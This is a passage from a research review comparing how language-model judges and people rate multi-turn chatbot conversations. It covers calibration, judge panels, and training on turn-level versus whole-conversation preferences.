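Smith and colleagues estimated how much each turn contributed to people's final rating of a chatbot, using roughly 270 chats with four chatbots, and found that later turns generally contributed more. Crowdworkers marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on the same qualities. Every chat ended after the same number of messages, so the last reply did not mark where the user succeeded or gave up.

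They suggest that the workers remembered recent replies better. In the psychological research they cite, recent information has a stronger effect when people judge immediately, as these workers did. Another possible reason is that the first replies were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot. BlenderBot 3B, generally the best of the four, had little or no advantage in the first turn or two and did better later.

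Neither the search studies nor this one tested how judges weigh early and late turns. Researchers could test this by fitting the same model to a judge's final ratings and comparing the two sets of weights.

### What decides between two chatbots

People also weigh qualities such as accuracy and style against each other. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with two models at once about a topic of their choice, sending both the same messages. After at least three turns, participants chose the better model or called a tie, first on four qualities and then overall.

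Participants called an overall tie in only about 10% of comparisons, but they called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65%. On task performance and reasoning, the tie rate ranged from 32% among people aged 18 to 34 to 39% among those aged 55 and over. Ties on communication style were less common, at 17% to 20%.

Something other than task performance often decided the overall result. In the youngest group, 32% of comparisons were ties on task performance but only 9.7% were ties overall, so in at least 22% of comparisons participants picked an overall winner even though they saw no difference in how well the models did the task. Style is a likely reason, because participants usually saw a difference in style.

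The tasks may have been too easy to reveal differences in the models' performance. Users were asking for information in most conversations, and GPT-4.1 rated 92.6% of all conversations as having achieved the user's goal. If both models answer a question correctly, a judge that looks mainly for errors has little basis for choosing between them, but a person can still prefer the one that explains the answer better.

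Preferences also differed between groups, especially by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Some of this is probably noise, since many of the 28 models had similar scores and a small change in score could move a model several places. But if people do have different preferences, a single verdict can't match all of them.

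People may not separate qualities as neatly as a list of criteria does. In a pilot study, 514 participants rated models on 30 scales. When Petrova and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treated task effectiveness and reasoning as separate qualities, the estimated correlation between the two was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so this suggests participants' answers hardly distinguished effectiveness from reasoning. A judge that scores such criteria one by one may give weight to distinctions that people don't make.

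### Comparing the weights of people and judges

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, estimated weights for both people and judges. They used pairs of code completions, code edits and chat replies from which a developer had chosen one. They listed ways the answers differed, such as clarity and error handling, and had a language model mark which answer was better on each. They then fitted one model to predict the developers' choices from these marks and a separate model to predict each judge's choices.

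Judges and developers gave significantly different weights to eight items. In chats about programming, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. For code completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear.

This finding supports the weighting explanation more directly than the studies of search and chat do, but it doesn't distinguish a judge that gives clarity little weight from one that fails to notice unclear code. It also covers only single answers, so it doesn't show that judges' and people's weights differ more for whole conversations.

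### Conversations between strangers

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, by Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, tests how well judges predict people's ratings of their own conversations. It uses CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards, the participants answered questions about how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well it went. The researchers combined the answers into a success score for each of 1,636 conversations.

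Four models scored the conversations from 0 to 10. The highest Spearman correlation with the participants' scores was 0.32, for Phi-4-Multimodal when it listened to the recording and summarised it before scoring, compared with 0.21 when it read the transcript. The other two models that could process sound did better with transcripts, so access to tone of voice didn't reliably help.

Züfle and colleagues also tested whether judges could pick the more successful of two conversations. One test paired each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. The other used 1,000 less extreme pairs, whose success scores differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

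| Method | Extreme pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer transcript | 83.2% | 61.3% |
| Best judge, scoring each conversation separately | 94.3% | 66.4% |
| Best judge, comparing the two directly | 91.0% | 64.8% |

The judges could identify a very good or very bad conversation, but on ordinary pairs even the best judge did only about five points better than always choosing the longer transcript. Length was probably informative because people who enjoy a conversation keep talking. In direct comparisons, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Omni chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, and Phi-4's accuracy was 50% on both sets.

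Some of the low agreement may come from private knowledge, since a participant can be bored without showing it, and some may come from noise in the participants' scores. The study doesn't estimate how reliable those scores were, so the CANDOR results don't show how much each contributes.

### Phone calls judged by onlookers

The same study has a second test in which private knowledge can't be the reason. Its Voice Arena Goal Dataset contains 200 calls in which someone booked a flight for two people or moved one passenger to another flight. For each of 40 tasks, the callers spoke with four AI systems and a human agent. An average of four onlookers then compared the calls in pairs, choosing which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human.

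| Method | Task success | Sounding human |
|---|---|---|
| One onlooker compared with the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Always choose the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Best judge | 64.7% | 67.2% |

On task success, no judge beat the rule of always choosing the shorter call. Like the judges, the onlookers had no access to the caller's private thoughts, but they agreed with each other far more than the judges agreed with them. The onlookers' high agreement also means that noise in the human choices can't explain most of the difference. Their agreement may be somewhat inflated, though, because Züfle and colleagues left out pairs without a majority for either call, which removed 137 of 397 pairs on task success.

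Faulty transcripts may have lowered the results. The 64.7% is Qwen2.5-Omni's average across transcripts from two speech-recognition programs, and its scores on the two sets were about 17 points apart. With the better transcripts, the judge scored about 73%, which is higher than the rule's score but still 11 points below the onlookers'.

In CANDOR, a long chat between strangers was usually a success, but a long booking call often meant trouble. A judge that always favours longer conversations would therefore do well on CANDOR and badly on the booking calls. Qwen3-Omni may have favoured longer calls. When it listened to the calls, it chose the better one for task success only 38.4% of the time, close to the 35% that a judge would get by always choosing the longer call.

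All four judges were fairly small open-weight models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. In *RankJudge*, a small model of this kind was far worse at finding flaws than the best judges, so the strongest current models might do much better on these judgments. Züfle and colleagues adjusted the judges' scores to a common scale, but this doesn't change which conversation a judge ranks higher.

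### When people see no difference

As with the group chats that Samanta and colleagues tested, people and judges can disagree because people more readily call a tie. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-PAL*, compared an assistant that remembered a user's earlier sessions with one that didn't. A language model played the users. GPT-4-turbo and two students judged the same 80 pairs of dialogues:

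| Question and rater | Assistant with memory | Tie | Assistant without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what the user needed: judge | 45 | 4 | 31 |
| Understood what the user needed: people | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| Suited the user's preferences: judge | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| Suited the user's preferences: people | 41 | 11 | 28 |

These totals limit how often the judge and the students could have agreed. On what the user needed, they could have matched on at most 58 of 80 pairs, or 73%, however well the judge understood the dialogues. On preferences, the limit is 70 pairs, or 88%.

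The scoring procedure at least partly explains the judge's lack of ties. GPT-4-turbo scored each pair six times, and Huang and colleagues recorded a tie only when the two average scores were exactly equal. Some of the human ties may also reflect disagreement, because a vote between two students has no winner when they prefer different dialogues. Without ties, the kappa between the judge and people was 0.54 for needs and 0.62 for preferences.

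### Participants and onlookers

Participants know what they wanted and how the conversation felt, but this doesn't mean that onlookers can't predict their choices. Mittal and colleagues had other people judge a sample of the coding examples. The table compares how often their majority and the best judge matched the choice of the developer who had asked for the code:

| Type of answer | Majority of onlookers | Best judge |
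|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 83.3% | 68.1% |
| Chat reply | 70.0% | 67.4% |
| Code edit | 66.7% | 56.1% |

The judges' figures count only cases where they kept their verdict after the two answers swapped places, which probably inflates the figures. The onlookers' figures come from only 30 examples, so the small difference on chat replies could easily be due to chance. The onlookers' lead on code completions is harder to dismiss. Those onlookers didn't have the developer's private knowledge either, so the judges must have missed or misjudged something else.

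Participants and onlookers may notice different things in a whole conversation. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot 3B with a model of the same size that had no special training for dialogue, and with a version of BlenderBot that gave shorter replies. Onlookers read two conversations and chose the chatbot that sounded more human, a method from *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) that lets researchers reuse old conversations. Participants rated only their own conversation, and Smith and colleagues calculated how often one chatbot's rating would beat the other's:

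| BlenderBot 3B sounds more human than | Onlookers | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| The model without dialogue training | 54% | 73% |
| The version with shorter replies | 77% | 59% |

Participants may have noticed nonsensical replies more because they were waiting for an answer to their own message. Onlookers could see the difference in length side by side. But the two groups also used different formats, so the results may have more to do with comparing versus scoring than with taking part versus looking on.

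The right standard depends on what the judge is for. If a developer wants to know whether users were satisfied, the users' own ratings are the obvious standard. Onlookers' ratings are more useful for determining whether the assistant contradicted itself or booked the wrong date, because they are easier to check.

Satisfaction also differs from benefit. In the cold-water experiment, most people chose the trial with more pain because it ended better. Similarly, an assistant might earn a higher rating by ending with a warm message, even if it didn't help more. Users may also change their minds once they act on its advice. Onlookers can make this mistake too, as the satisfaction ratings in *GAUGE* showed.

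To test the information explanation properly, researchers would need ratings of the same conversations from participants, several onlookers and a judge. If onlookers predict the participants' ratings much better than the judge does, the judge is missing something visible in the conversation. If they do no better, private knowledge or noise is the more likely cause of the judge's disagreement with participants.

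## Can better judging procedures close the gap?

Judges agree with people most when a person has already worked out what matters in a conversation and asks the judge a yes-or-no question about it. This mostly avoids the gap instead of closing it, because the judge no longer has to assess the whole conversation. Researchers have also tried splitting conversations into parts, giving judges concepts from linguistics, combining several judges and correcting their scores. These methods have brought smaller gains, some of which come from how a study counts ties or measures error.

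### Splitting the conversation

A judge that loses track of a long conversation might do better if it assessed one part at a time. *MELISSA*, a method from a workshop on multi-turn interactions, breaks a conversation into parts at several levels for a judge to assess. It then learns from human ratings how the judge's scores usually differ from people's, and corrects for the difference. An optional last step audits the scores and may change them.

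The test used 100 technical interviews that AI systems had conducted and experts had rated. The correction alone cut the error in the scores by more than half. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did better than Claude 3.5 without it. The audit had mixed results because it often changed scores that were already accurate.

This is weak evidence that splitting helps a judge keep track of a conversation. The paper attributes the improvement to how the judges used the scale, not to their getting better at telling good interviews from bad ones. Removing a constant error makes the scores more accurate, but the judge still misses the same contradictions.

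Splitting can also hide what connects the parts. In *ToolTurns*, a judge that saw only part of the record mistook correct figures for invented ones. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* allows a rough comparison between judging snippets and judging whole conversations, using recorded chats between strangers. Qwen3-Omni picked the more successful of two ordinary conversations 59.3% of the time when it compared short audio snippets, and 61.3% when it read both full transcripts. On extreme pairs, Qwen2.5-Omni did better with snippets than with transcripts (62.1% against 55.0%). These comparisons also change the input from text to sound, so they can't isolate the effect of splitting.

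Züfle and colleagues also had judges summarise a conversation, or answer survey questions about it, before scoring it. All three judges given recordings did best with one of these extra steps, but three of the four given transcripts did best when asked for a score directly. Asking InterMT's judges for reasons also had an uneven effect.

### A question written for one conversation

In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested whether a precise question helps. Each of their 273 test conversations ends with a user message that a model must answer. A human rater also wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the model's final reply alone. For the user whose girlfriend has a nut allergy, the question is whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people about whether a reply passed:

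| What the final reply had to do | Judge reads the whole conversation | Judge answers the written question |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction from the first turn | 44% | 92% |
| Use something the user mentioned earlier | 38% | 95% |
| Edit the right version of a text | 32% | 95% |
| Stay consistent with earlier replies | 31% | 94% |
| Overall | 37% | 94% |

The starting agreement of 37% was unusually poor. People failed about 77% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them 77% of the time. For agreement to be only 37%, the judge must have passed at least half of the replies people failed, even if it also failed every reply they passed. The result with written questions is still strong, since the judge passed about as many replies as people did, which puts kappa at roughly 0.83.

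But the rater has already done the hard part, recognising that the allergy matters to the dessert request, so the judge doesn't need to read the conversation. The judge also checks for only one fault, so it would pass a nut-free recipe that tastes terrible. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also left out conversations whose question was too hard for current models, which probably raised the 94% figure.

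Raters needed 74 minutes on average to turn a model's draft into a finished test conversation, and 154 minutes to write one from scratch. That much work may be worthwhile for a benchmark that developers use many times, but nobody can do it for every new chat.

Having a model write the criteria would be cheaper, but it may not bring judges closer to people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the clearer criteria that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote made judges agree more with each other but not with people. The model saw no human ratings, so it may have resolved each ambiguity as other models would and the human raters wouldn't. If so, precision alone isn't enough, and written questions help mainly because they contain a person's view of what matters.

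A recent judge can also answer a clear question about a whole conversation, at least a short one. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, two speech models talked for a minute in assigned roles, such as doctor and patient. Claude Opus 5 read the transcript and judged whether a model had kept to its role, answering "yes", "partly" or "no". It agreed with the expert majority 89% of the time when "partly" was counted as "yes". On the three-step scale, the correlation was 0.74. The experts chose "partly" 40% less often than the judge did, so part of the disagreement was about what counts as "partly".

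In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with people more often when it had fewer labels to choose from. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled what happened to a model's original claim in four-turn conversations where the user disagreed with the model. Where two human coders had agreed on the label, the judge matched them in only 44.9% of cases when it chose among four labels. When it chose only between keeping and dropping the claim, it matched them in 85.2%. Random guessing would also improve, but by less, from 25% to 50% if every label were equally common. With only two labels, a developer no longer learns which of the finer labels applied.

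### Concepts from linguistics

A judge might also misread a conversation because it overlooks what each message is meant to do. In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts that address this. One had GPT-4o label every message with its dialogue acts, such as asking a question, giving feedback or thanking someone, before choosing the better of two candidate replies. The other had it first compare the replies on twelve principles of good conversation, including whether they were relevant and gave enough information.

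All the conversations had at least four user messages. GPT-4o saw each pair of replies once in each order and got credit only if it chose correctly both times. Ramnath and colleagues also combined the methods. If the two choices based on dialogue acts conflicted, they used the principles. If those choices also conflicted, they used a plain judge that explained its choice.

| Dataset | Plain judge | Dialogue acts | Principles | Combination |
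|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test set | 55.9% | 59.8% | 49.8% | 64.1% |
| Anthropic, training set | 57.8% | 60.2% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| WildFeedback | 75.0% | 72.7% | 62.2% | 80.2% |
| Nectar | 75.9% | 76.9% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Dialogue acts alone helped on three datasets and hurt on the fourth. The gain on Anthropic's test set was 3.9 points, but accuracy there varied by almost two points when Ramnath and colleagues reran the same method. The effect also depended on the judge. On the same test set, dialogue acts raised accuracy by only 0.7 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and lowered it by 3.9 points with Qwen2.5, an open-weight model.

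Much of the combination's advantage comes from the scoring rule, which counts conflicting choices as errors. Any method that settles more conflicts can therefore gain accuracy, even by guessing. On Anthropic's test set, the choices based on dialogue acts conflicted in 15.9% of cases. The later steps settled about two-thirds of these conflicts, but were wrong more often than right. Tossing a coin for every remaining conflict would give 68% accuracy with dialogue acts alone and 67% with the combination. On the other datasets, the same calculation leaves the combination ahead by one or two points.

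The gain was about the same in longer conversations, though it should have been larger if the labels helped a judge keep track of the conversation. On the three datasets with enough long conversations, the combination beat the plain judge by 8.4, 5.2 and 4.6 points when there were at least four user messages, and by 8.0, 5.3 and 4.2 points when there were at least seven. The method also judges only the final reply, so these results don't show whether the concepts would help with judging whole conversations.

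### Combining several judges

One judge may favour long answers and another a friendly tone. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, tried to even out such quirks by training a small evaluator, MTDEval, on the choices of five large models. The five compared about 11,000 pairs of complete dialogues, both overall and on ten qualities. MTDEval gives each dialogue a score f, and the difference between two scores predicts which dialogue is better:

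P(B better than A) = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The formula does the same job as the Bradley–Terry model. Training also estimates how often each judge chooses A when A is better and how often it chooses B when B is better. A vote from a judge that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while a vote from one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. One 90% judge would therefore outweigh four 60% judges, whose votes together multiply the odds by about 5 (1.5⁴).

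This method works only if the judges make independent mistakes. The program isn't given the correct answers, so it has to infer which dialogue is better from the votes and its own scores. If all five judges overrate polished but unhelpful dialogues, it will treat them as reliable and learn the same preference.

For the human test, ten students talked with two chatbots each, for 2 to 10 turns. Five researchers chose 600 of these dialogues and rated them. The table compares MTDEval with four of the five models that trained it and with ArmoRM, the reward model it started from:

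| Evaluator | Pearson correlation with ratings | Spearman correlation with ratings | Same choice as people, ties included | Same choice, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDEval | 0.66 | 0.52 | 65.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.46 | 66.3% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 68.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.44 | 64.9% | 78.2% |
| Grok-3 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 66.7% | 79.4% |
| ArmoRM | 0.59 | 0.37 | 61.3% | 76.4% |

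MTDEval did clearly better than ArmoRM but only about as well as the much larger models. Judging from the percentages, the test appears to have used 300 pairs, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. MTDEval's main advantage is speed, at a tenth of a second per dialogue. It agreed with people less often than GPT-4o on which dialogue was more accurate (72% of pairs compared with 86%), but more often on which was more conversational (79% compared with 59%).

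All of these figures are far above the 52.5% that InterMT's judges reached on pairs of conversations. The judge models are about the same age, so newer models can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that these dialogues were text-only and came from different chatbots, which made the better one easier to recognise.

*CultureConverse* (2026) tested combined judges more directly. It scored conversations about cultural matters in East and Southeast Asia with 11 judges and with all 165 possible panels of three. The best single judge, GPT-5 mini, differed from the human consensus by 0.58 points on average. The best panel's average difference was slightly smaller, but fewer of its scores fell within one point of the consensus.

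A panel brings little improvement when its members make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors of equal size and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, averaging leaves this share of the error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

Averaging three judges' scores reduces the error variance to a third of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 87% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, adding more judges can't reduce it below 80%.

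### Putting scores on the same scale

Judges that rank replies in the same order can still differ in how strict they are. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges marked the same replies from 14 models against the same yes-or-no criteria. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of tasks, the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B passed 64.3%, and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2%. A developer who switched judges could mistake this difference for a change in the chatbot. GPT-OSS was stricter than Claude on average, but it gave its own replies a slightly higher pass rate than Claude gave them.

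Calibration corrects for this by comparing each judge with people on a fixed set of conversations. Züfle and colleagues chose 32 of the recorded chats between strangers as such an anchor set, after trying 1,000 random selections. A new judge scores all 32, and its scores then go through a straight-line formula:

calibrated score = a + b × judge's score

Here b is the standard deviation of the human scores divided by that of the judge's scores, and a shifts the calibrated scores so that their average equals the human average. The human scores for the 32 chats average 0.785, with a standard deviation of 0.094. Suppose a judge's scores for the same chats average 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A chat it scores at 7.5 is one standard deviation above its average, so the calibrated score is 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88.

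Züfle and colleagues then applied the correction to the flight-booking calls, which they hadn't used to fit it. They measured the distance between the judges' score distributions as the average amount the scores would have to move to make two distributions equal. For overall success, the distance fell from 1.44 to 0.29.

Because b is positive, the correction doesn't change which of two conversations a judge ranks higher, so correlations and pairwise choices stay the same. When InterMT's judges rate whether text and images match over a conversation, they agree exactly with people 13% of the time, and their scores have a correlation of 0.15 with people's. Calibration could raise the exact agreement but not the correlation. Only a correction that treats parts of the conversation differently, for example by giving the ending more weight, can change the ranking.

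Matching the distributions doesn't guarantee that individual scores become more accurate. If r is the Pearson correlation between judge and people, and σ² is the variance of the human scores, the average squared error after calibration is 2(1 − r)σ². Giving every conversation the average human score produces an error of σ², so the calibrated judge does worse than that unless r is above 0.5. The best judge of the chats had a Spearman correlation of 0.32. If its Pearson correlation was similar, its error would be about 36% larger than that of a constant score. Multiplying b by r, and adjusting a to keep the averages equal, would reduce the error to 10% below that of the constant score.

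### Whether people still need to rate conversations

Some researchers already let judges replace people for routine scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* compared six judges with 12 annotators and chose GPT-5 mini for this role. On whether a conversation passed overall, GPT-5 mini reached an F1 of 0.94, the same as people reached with each other, and GPT-5 reached 0.97. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes that it found. It can be misleading when most conversations pass, because if 90% did, a judge that passed everything would score 0.95. The test also had only 37 conversations. On more detailed scores, the other four judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

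Other studies still rely on human judgment. Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to describe what happened in the conversations they collected but ranked the chatbots entirely by people's choices. Chen and colleagues took InterMT's preferences from people and tested models only as possible assistants. *MELISSA* reports large gains from correction but concludes that good human ratings remain essential. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* accepts judges for a first pass but recommends that people review decisions that affect safety.

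Noise in human ratings can't explain every disagreement between model judges and people, although the usual defense of the judges is that human ratings are expensive and unreliable too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. But the voice-agent judges differed from people most on two measures of safety, while people differed from each other most on other measures. Llama 3.3 70B also often chose the wrong label out of four, even where both human coders agreed.

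A judge can also agree closely with people on a narrow question that is the wrong one to ask. *ToolTurns* ranked assistants by dialogue quality and by how many dialogues they completed, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23. A developer who replaced people with a judge of dialogue quality could therefore choose an assistant that gets less done.

Even calibration needs some human scores, so much of the dispute is about how many conversations people must rate. Thirty-two may be enough to estimate a judge's average and spread, but not to show that it can distinguish better conversations from worse ones. With a true correlation of 0.3, a sample of 32 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the measured value could easily be close to zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 330 conversations. Developers could reuse those ratings to test every new judge, as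 long as the rated conversations still resembled their chatbots' current ones.

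## Training on turn preferences or on whole-conversation preferences

Turn preferences seem a more reliable basis for training chatbots if model judges agree with people more on single turns. They are also safer in one respect, because rewarding a system for distant outcomes can teach it plans that people can't assess. But rewarding a chatbot one reply at a time doesn't encourage replies that help later in the conversation, such as clarifying questions. In experiments with simulated users, training on longer stretches of conversation produced better results, although model judges provided many of the scores.

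### A clarifying question

Suppose a user asks for a short speech for Saturday without naming the occasion. The assistant can write one at once and correct it later, or it can first ask what the speech is for. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 1:

| | Answers at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second reply | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mean turn score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the user gets a suitable speech | 50% | 80% |

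Training on the best next reply favours answering at once, although asking first has the same mean turn score and a higher chance of success. Even if the judge agreed perfectly with people about every reply, training on the next reply alone would teach the chatbot to guess the occasion rather than ask.

A turn-level rater could still prefer the question because they expect it to lead to a better speech. A turn preference can therefore mean either that a reply is better now or that it will probably lead to a better conversation. InterMT's turn criteria, such as clear text and a good fit with the context, cover only the reply and what came before it.

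The main argument against whole-conversation preferences is that they provide a weak signal. If a developer compares one conversation of each kind and counts only success, half the pairs are ties. In the other half, asking first wins 80% of the time, but a poor judge hides most of this advantage. The next table shows how many pairs the developer needs before the preference for asking is two standard errors away from an even split:

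| Judge's accuracy on pairs with a winner | How often it favours asking first | Pairs needed, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 22 |
| 60% | 56% | 560 |
| 52.5% | 51.5% | 8,900 |

The last row uses the average accuracy of InterMT's judges on pairs of conversations. Training with a judge of that accuracy takes a lot of data, but it can still work if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always favours longer conversations, more data will only teach the chatbot to be long-winded. More data also doesn't help if a turn-level judge measures the wrong thing.

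### InterMT's reward models

Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of training with InterMT's human preferences. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that reads text and images, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A prefix preference compares two replies, y_w and y_l, that follow the same conversation history z. A chain preference compares two complete conversations, c_w and c_l, that start from the same question x. In both cases, w marks the one people preferred. Training minimises one of these losses:

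L_prefix = −E[log σ(r(y_w, z) − r(y_l, z))]

L_chain = −E[log σ(r(c_w, x) − r(c_l, x))]

Here r is the reward model's score, E is the average over all pairs, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the preferred item scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The formulas are almost the same, but the chain model has a harder task. The conversations it compares can differ in every reply and every follow-up question, not just in one reply after the same history, and it has to infer from a single label which differences mattered.

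Chen and colleagues report that prefix models captured human preferences better. They tested the models on a tenth of the data and ensured that no opening question appeared in both the training and test sets. Because they trained judges rather than chatbots, the result shows which preferences are easier to predict, but not which produce a better assistant.

They also tested whether a model trained at one level could predict preferences at the other. This worked in both directions, but going from conversations to turns was consistently easier. That seems to contradict the finding that turn-level training works better. These invented accuracies show how both can be true:

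| Trained on | Tested on turns | Tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 70% | 60% |
| Conversations | 66% | 64% |

InterMT found that the turn-trained model does better on turns than the conversation-trained model does on conversations (70% against 64%), and that transfer from conversations to turns is easier than the reverse (66% against 60%). These findings don't show that turn-level training is the better choice for a developer who cares about whole conversations, because the conversation-trained model judges conversations better than the turn-trained model does (64% against 60%).

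Both findings could also just reflect the gap between turns and conversations. If turns are easier for any model to predict, models will score higher on turns whatever data they were trained on. InterMT's data collection may also have helped transfer from conversations to turns. Annotators based their conversation preferences on their turn ratings, so a model trained on conversation preferences was learning partly from judgements of turns.

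Chen and colleagues then trained judges on the early turns of conversations and tested them on later ones, keeping data and computation equal. Training on more turns improved predictions for later turns, but the benefit faded as the test turns got further away. They suggest this is because early turns lose relevance and users' intentions change. In InterMT, a model played the user, so real users' intentions might change more or less. Either way, ratings of short conversations seem to be a limited substitute for ratings of long ones.

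### Preferences between whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) that only a full conversation shows whether the assistant reached its goal. They also use the example of a clarifying question. A rater who sees only the question doesn't know what the user will reply or whether the assistant will use the reply well. In bargaining, a seller's high opening price may look like a bad move but turn out to be part of a good strategy.

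Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), has the chatbot compete against itself:

1. The chatbot holds two conversations from the same starting point.
2. A preference model estimates which finished conversation is better.
3. A second model learns to estimate, from any point in a conversation, how likely it is to win.
4. Training makes replies that improve those chances more likely, while keeping the chatbot close to its original version.

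In the mathematical version of the method, the new probability of a reply y after history x is proportional to

μ(y | x)^(αη) × π(y | x)^(1 − αη) × e^(ηQ(x, y))

π is the chatbot's current probability of giving the reply, μ is the original version's, and Q is the chance that the finished conversation wins, minus a penalty for moving away from the original version. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and α sets the pull towards the original.

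In the speech example, suppose the chatbot asks first half the time and a tie counts as half a win. Its conversations then win 57.5% of the time when it asks and 42.5% when it answers at once. With η at 1 and no pull towards the original model, one update raises the probability of asking from 50% to about 54%. This increase doesn't depend on the second turn's high score, because the final result alone determines the reward.

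Shani and colleagues prove that repeated updates lead to a Nash equilibrium, here a chatbot that no alternative beats on average after counting the penalty for moving away from the original. The proof covers an idealised version of the method, not the neural networks in their experiments. Because MTPO uses preferences directly, it can handle circular preferences, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce.

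They tested the method on simulated lessons in which a teacher model didn't know how the student liked to learn. For comparison, they trained other teachers on single turns, with a judge choosing between two replies by their expected effect on the whole lesson. Gemini Ultra then compared 1,000 finished lessons for each pair of teachers:

| Comparison | Small model (770 million parameters) | Larger model (3 billion) |
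|---|---|---|
| Reward model for whole lessons beats reward model for turns | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO beats reward model for turns | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO beats reward model for whole lessons | 71% | 86% |

The MTPO figures are for its better variant, and the range comes from two entries in the published table that don't quite add up to 100%. Only the first row isolates the effect of the feedback level, because both teachers in that row learned from a reward model. Whole-lesson feedback had a small advantage for the small model and a large one for the larger model.

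Another set of teachers learned from pairs of replies that the software compared after continuing each one to the end of the lesson. In comparisons by a smaller judge, the reward model for whole lessons still beat the equivalent model for turns 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that these estimates become outdated during training, because lessons continued by the old teacher don't reliably predict what the new one will do.

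Gemini Ultra provided the preferences used in training and also judged the results. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed to match its preferences, not those of people. The experiment therefore shows that training on a model's preferences between whole conversations produces conversations that the same model prefers. Whether people would also prefer them is uncertain, because model judges often disagree with people about whole conversations.

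A second experiment used a more objective outcome, the price at which a simulated dealer sold a car. MTPO trained on preference data averaged a reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data and 58.4 for training on the price itself. Preferences between whole conversations can therefore carry nearly all the information needed to learn a long-term goal. But this goal was the dealer's, and a customer would presumably have preferred a lower price.

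### Preferences between segments

A whole conversation may be too large a unit to compare, because most of its turns may have nothing to do with the result. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, point out that training on a failed conversation also discourages the good replies in it. A successful conversation may have gone well only because the other speaker was more cooperative. *SDPO* therefore compares segments of a few turns.

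In one of their examples, a character called Isabelle tries to persuade Amara, who dislikes discomfort, to go camping. Isabelle gives in and agrees to a hotel, which earns her 2 out of 10 for reaching her goal. The method then takes three steps:

1. GPT-4o finds the turn where the conversation went wrong. It chooses the third, in which Isabelle makes an unconvincing case for a nearby campsite.
2. The software restarts the conversation from just before that turn five times and keeps the best result. In that version, Isabelle accepts a day in the park and suggests trying one easy night of camping later, which earns her a 6.
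3. GPT-4o selects the part of the new conversation that made the difference, turns 3 to 5. The software pairs it with the same number of turns from the failed version.

Training uses an extension of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot itself instead of first training a reward model. For each pair of segments, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × Σ [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

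The sum runs over the chatbot's replies in the segments, and each reply's probability is conditioned on the conversation before it. π is the current model, π_ref is a fixed copy from before training, and β is 0.1. Isabelle speaks twice in each segment. If training makes both good replies twice as likely and both bad ones half as likely, the implied probability that the good segment is preferred rises from 50% to 57%.

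Using segments of equal length also solves a mathematical problem. The derivation of this loss adds the same unknown constant for every turn, and the constants cancel only if the preferred and rejected examples have the same number of turns. Complete conversations usually differ in length, so their constants usually don't cancel.

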